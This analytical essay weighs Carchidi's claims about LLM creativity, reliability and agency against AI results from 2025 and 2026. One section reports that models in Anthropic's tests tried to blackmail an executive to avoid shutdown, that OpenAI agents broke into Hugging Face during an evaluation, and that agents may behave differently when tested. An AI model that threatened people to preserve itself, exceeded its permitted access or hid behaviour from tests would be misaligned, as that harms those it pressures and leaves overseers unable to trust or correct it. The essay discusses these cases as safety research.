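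LLMs did better on other tests. Jason Pohl of UC Berkeley reports that the Berkeley linguist Gašper Beguš and his team asked several versions of ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 3.1 to analyze and diagram 120 complex sentences. OpenAI's o1 drew far better diagrams than the others. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) tried a version of the "glart" question on newer models and judged the answers "linguistically excellent". Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer that Murphy and colleagues had wanted and added a sensible caveat about how the invented verb might work. Futrell and Mahowald, who are language scientists, weren't sure how to answer the question themselves. They admit that they picked an easy target and that single prompts are a poor way to evaluate a model, but their result still shows how quickly this kind of evidence goes out of date.

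By 2026 Carchidi had stopped relying on models' failures to make his case. In *'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* he writes that comprehension and reliability are "not what is at stake", and that even a flawless system would only be carrying out what people had specified. This makes his argument much stronger, because better test scores cannot refute it. For the same reason, he can no longer cite a model's failures as evidence for it. The argument now depends entirely on the claim that people are free from control by stimuli in a way that LLMs are not.

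### Agents and Moltbook

Carchidi argues that agents, which are LLMs connected to tools so that they can take a series of actions, still start from a user's prompt and serve that user's goal, even though they seem to need less from their surroundings than chatbots do. His example is Anthropic's Claude Code, which gathers context, edits and runs software, checks the results and repeats until it is done. He found the same reliance on a user in all 18 designs in a catalogue of agents, including one in which the agent uses other data to anticipate what its user will want. In his view, a delay between the input and the action doesn't change this reliance.

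Here he comes close to Skinner's mistake. If the stimulus can be a prompt from hours ago, or anything the agent has received since, then an observer will always find a stimulus afterwards. The original prompt explains why the agent is running, but after several hundred steps it may explain very little about what the agent writes next.

He is more convincing about Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days, agents had written more than 120,000 posts, in which they discussed forming a union and founded a religion called Crustafarianism. To some people this looked like agents talking because they felt like it. Carchidi points out that people had to register the agents and direct them to post, and that a "heartbeat" function then prompted them at intervals to take part. He concludes that the posts were appropriate only as a simulation of human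 social media. The heartbeat explains why the agents kept posting, but not why they came up with Crustafarianism.

### Objections and replies

Many scientists would say that human speech also has causes, in the brain and in a person's past, which are too numerous and tangled to identify. Carchidi answers that this assumes what is in dispute. He says that when people try to name the cause of a remark, they stretch the word "cause" to cover whatever was happening at the time. Even a complete map of the brain would describe the mechanisms that make speech possible without explaining why the words suited the occasion.

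He is right that nobody has such an explanation. But failing to find a cause is weak evidence that there is none, and the contrast with LLMs may reflect a difference in what we know about people and LLMs more than a difference in what they are. Engineers gave LLMs a single, clearly marked place for input, while a living person constantly receives input through every sense, so nobody can check whether people would speak without any. Carchidi allows that science may one day explain ordinary language use, and claims only that people and LLMs seem to relate differently to their environments. That claim is easier to defend, but it is also compatible with human speech having causes.

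A second objection is that waiting for a prompt is a design choice. An engineer could leave a model running, feed its output back in as input and let it start conversations. In 2024 Carchidi conceded that one can imagine a machine that acts without prompting. He later replied that acting unprompted would not be enough. Other people would also have to find the machine's actions appropriate, without treating the machine as an extension of themselves. This requirement is reasonable, but he makes it almost impossible to meet. He says that a model always responds to input "unless programmed otherwise", and that programming it otherwise only reinforces his point. Since somebody has to program every machine, it is hard to see what a machine could do that he would count as free.

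The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell has tentatively suggested adding randomness to AI systems, which might make their output less tied to their input. Carchidi replies that a fruit fly that varies its turns at random is not exercising free will, and that creative speech is neither determined nor random. His reply rules out pure noise, but LLMs usually pick each token at random from a set of likely candidates, most of which would fit. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers, nearly all of them appropriate. Carchidi quotes the philosopher John Collins, who says of human speech that it is as if the speaker had "harnessed randomness" in a meaningful way. That also describes an LLM fairly well. Carchidi can still say that an LLM's answers are appropriate because it was trained on people's judgments, but children also learn what is appropriate from other people's reactions.

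Three researchers at the University of Michigan made the most direct challenge in a July 2026 commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They argue that LLMs are the first workable scientific models of the creative aspect of language use. They suggest that an LLM can suit its words to a situation because it represents millions of fine distinctions of meaning and its attention mechanism picks out the ones that matter in context. Producing one token at a time lets it form sentences that nobody has written, and reinforcement learning steers it toward what the situation calls for. They concede that LLMs still have trouble with irony and indirect requests. They direct their argument at Chomsky and do not mention Carchidi.

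He had answered a similar idea in 2024, when he argued that LLMs cannot serve as theories of human language because they neither display this kind of creativity nor explain it. But by creativity the Michigan researchers mean choosing apt words in a way that goes beyond fixed responses to stimuli, and LLMs plainly do a lot of that. Carchidi means speech that nothing in the situation causes. If he is right about what the term means, no model built from mechanisms could capture creativity, including a perfect model of the human brain. Creativity in the Michigan sense can at least be tested.

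### Malfunction or misalignment

Carchidi applies the same reasoning to safety research that tests for "scheming", in which a model covertly works against what its users want. In one well-known set of tests, Anthropic gave models access to the emails of a fictional company, and some of them tried to blackmail an executive who planned to shut them down. Carchidi argues that this behavior is a product of the test environment, not evidence that models have inclinations of their own, because a model cannot do otherwise than it does. He says that such research takes a malfunctioning system, one that fails to serve the ends people gave it, and relabels it "misaligned", which implies without justification that the system has intentions.

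He is right that terms like "scheming" can make a result sound more like a plot than the experiment justifies, and he cites other researchers who complain that these studies often leave key concepts vague. But "misaligned" can simply mean that a system reliably works toward results its developers did not want, without implying that it has intentions.

Changing the label does not change the danger either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the independent evaluator METR reported that August. Such a break-in does the same damage whether or not the agents could have chosen otherwise.

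"Malfunction" may even be the more misleading word, because it suggests the wrong remedy. A machine that breaks down usually becomes less capable, and engineers can guard against random faults with backups and spot checks. An agent that competently pursues the wrong result becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, and spot checks may miss the problem if it behaves differently when it detects a test. Engineers would need to plan for this even if Carchidi is right that nothing inside the agent is free.

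## How the results of 2025 and 2026 bear on his claims

Most of the relevant results came after Carchidi's March 2026 report for the New Lines Institute and the June 2026 version of his manuscript on creativity, so how they bear on his claims is largely inference. He did respond to a similar result from July 2025, when a version of Google's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In the March report, he replied that Gemini had answered only six problems in a fairly closed domain (it had solved five of the six), and he regarded the result as one more saturated benchmark and no evidence of reliability. That reply is weaker for research mathematics, where nobody knows the answers in advance.

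### Has progress stalled?

Carchidi has complained since 2024 that the field is short of new ideas, and he doubts that more data and computation can make up for the shortage. He does not say that models have stopped improving. In March he wrote that the deep learning revolution should come to an end, but "not for lack of progress".

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, quantified a related worry in October 2025, using charts that OpenAI had published for o1 and o3. On AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students, a reasoning model's score rose from about 20% to 80% when it used 100 times as much computation to answer. Getting the same improvement from additional reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times as much computation for that training. Companies could increase reinforcement learning this much only because they had started with so little of it. If a model's initial training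 uses 1 unit of computation and its reinforcement learning uses 0.01, then multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1. Doing so again raises it to 2, and a third time raises it to 11. Ord thought the leading companies were near that point. He also thought they had stopped getting much from larger initial training runs, so their remaining way to improve models was to spend more on every answer.

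The next year went better for believers in scaling than this suggested. When Epoch AI opened FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The score does not refute Ord directly, because it doesn't show how much computation the answers took. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes that part of his explanation.

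His claim about initial training looks worse. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same unseen text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The faster rate raises the probability that a model typically gives to the right token by about 17% a year, compared with about 2% before.

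This measurement leaves out reinforcement learning, so longer chains of reasoning cannot explain the change. Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and adds Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. OpenAI's test used only code, however, so the gain may be smaller on other subjects.

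In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong commenter gw (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation for the acceleration. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up initial training for two years. It fixed the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used computing power it could not use before. If gw is right, the steep slope may not last, and people who thought in 2025 that initial training had stalled were correct about OpenAI. But in that case, more machine-learning research could remove the obstacle, so it was not a fundamental limit in Carchidi's sense.

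Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, so both ways of using more computation have worked.

The evidence most favorable to Carchidi comes from Epoch AI, which looked for a speed-up on four measures of capability around the time reasoning models arrived. It found none on WeirdML V2, a test in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch says this may be because recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that kind of setting, which fits Carchidi's view that models do best at what companies have trained them for. However, progress on WeirdML did continue at a steady rate.

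### Can LLMs reason and find new results?

Carchidi's March report cites two studies from 2025 in which researchers graded whole proofs, not just final answers. On problems from the 2025 USA Math Olympiad, the models showed "flawed logic, unjustified assumptions, and a lack of creativity". On a second set, of 200 problems, they often made errors in individual steps or relied on premises that did not exist.

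Those findings were soon outdated. First Proof, a challenge that began in February 2026, gives AI models research-level questions that require proofs. Howlett reported that June, in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026), that the best model got six or seven of the ten questions in the second batch basically right. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

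The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems. That is a remarkable rate for research, where a mathematician may spend years on a single problem. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Carchidi warns about this sort of error, although human mathematicians make it too.

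On October 26 OpenAI released a more important proof. Yang–Mills theory describes, among other things, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used its quantum version for decades without a proof that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI's AI proved that it is, for the pure theory, which has no matter. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026).

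That criticism gives some support to Carchidi's explanation, borrowed from Kambhampati, that LLMs work by approximate retrieval, because the model had a great deal of relevant human work to draw on. But the finished proof was not there to retrieve, and human mathematicians also build on earlier work. If "approximate retrieval" can include combining known methods into a proof that experts had failed to find, it is not much of a limitation. The success was also not isolated. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced the same day that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve.

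Carchidi could still count some of this mathematics as support for his view. About 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with code for a proof checker, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a symbolic program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. In his May 2025 report, Carchidi classified both DeepMind's AlphaProof and Kambhampati's system, which runs an LLM in a loop with a symbolic checker, as neuro-symbolic. By that standard, an LLM working with Lean is also neuro-symbolic.

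Companies have also been moving in this direction. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon, explained their interest. He said people are recognizing that the key to general intelligence is combining the insights of machine learning with the precision of mathematics. Carchidi would object to little in this explanation, except perhaps the reference to general intelligence.

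However, in these systems the LLM comes up with the steps of the proof and the strategy behind them. Lean helps a lot by identifying steps that fail. The other 55% or so of the papers came without Lean code, so there is no evidence that a checker contributed to them. The checked proofs therefore support Carchidi's recommendation to pair neural networks with symbolic tools much more strongly than his diagnosis that LLMs cannot really reason. They also support the recommendation mainly for mathematics and software, where people can state exactly what would count as success.

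### Are they reliable?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026), a Google study of 18 models, comes close to measuring the two things Carchidi asks for, accuracy and consistency. The researchers built its 544 questions, which are easy for people, from questions that some model had already gotten wrong. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

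A drop of this size doesn't require any strange brittleness. If a model has a 97% chance of being right each time, and its errors are independent, its chance of being right five times in a row is

$$0.97^5 \approx 0.86$$

But this is also why Carchidi's point matters in practice. A tiny error rate on a benchmark becomes a large chance of failure when a system has to be right many times in a row, as an agent does over a long task. Kelly and colleagues similarly conclude that ordinary benchmarks show how well a model can perform but not how badly.

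Two details limit how far the result generalizes. The questions came from known failures, so they probably overstate how often models fail at easy tasks. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. On text-only work, the top models may be much more consistent than 86% suggests.

The older evidence in Carchidi's March report showed much larger variation. In the October 2025 study of the characters that separate examples in a prompt, GPT-4o's best and worst scores on MMLU differed by 45.6%. In another study, scores on a mathematics benchmark varied by up to 8% when researchers ran the same model on different hardware. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the best models have probably become much steadier since then, though still not steady enough to meet his standard.

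He also argues that benchmark scores transfer poorly to real work. In March 2026, METR reported supporting evidence in its *Notes*. It examined software fixes that AI agents had written for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. All of the fixes had passed the benchmark's automated tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. METR cautions that more human feedback or better prompting might improve the agents' work, so the result concerns how to interpret the scores and does not establish a limit on what the agents can do.

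### Can machine learning do safety-critical work?

Carchidi wrote in March that even the most capable models "cannot be trusted to operate safely" without human supervision where a failure would cause harm. Driverless cars are the obvious test of this categorical claim. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

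Carchidi had warned that driverless cars are more likely to crash or freeze the less familiar their surroundings are, and the same article describes a failure in an unfamiliar setting, a partly closed freeway. Several Waymo cars entered the construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Waymo says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. By the end of the month the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

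Both facts can be true because they involve different standards. The crash record compares Waymo with human drivers, including those who are tired, drunk or distracted. Carchidi wants guarantees, as in aviation, and he says that nobody would accept air travel if one flight in five crashed. That is a good argument against putting an LLM in charge of an airliner, since flying is already extremely safe, but a poor one against replacing human drivers, who injure people far more often than Waymo's cars do. Waymo is already replacing them on a large scale, with more than half a million rides a week on city streets in November.

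He has two better replies. The first is that the cars do not work alone. In his March report, he notes that Waymo relies on remote human operators, who seem to have been overwhelmed during the San Francisco power cut, and that it pays people to close doors that passengers leave open. The second is that the worst failures are rare, so a good average can hide them. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so we would expect only three or four deaths in 270 million miles of average driving. That is too few for a reliable comparison, even if the record on injuries is now hard to dismiss.

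### Can models work without a skilled person steering them?

In 2025, Carchidi described a model that no longer relies on its user's intelligence as a major shift. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures something close to this by estimating how often the company's agents finished tasks from its researchers without further help. In October 2026, the agents finished an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

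The average hides large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The researchers chose which tasks to delegate, so these are not random samples of research work. The figures overstate the agents' ability if the researchers avoided tasks they expected an agent to fail, and the doubling since March understates the progress if they delegated harder tasks as the agents improved.

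OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) gives a clearer picture of what people still contribute. The company announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a system. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would still work under human supervision.

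Carchidi can fairly say that the shift he described has not fully happened. Somebody at OpenAI still has to know which experiment is worth running and whether the result makes sense. But models' dependence on people's instructions and clues, which he complained of, is shrinking fast. The October mathematics model usually received one prompt per problem, and a problem statement contains few clues about how to solve it. METR's evaluations of public models also suggest this trend. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report quick progress in the abilities needed for AI research and say these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

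Letting AI agents work independently is expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users as much as $23,000. Ord had expected progress to depend increasingly on paying for computation each time someone uses a model, and these figures are consistent with that. They don't support Carchidi's claims much, because an agent's cost doesn't change whether it finished the job.
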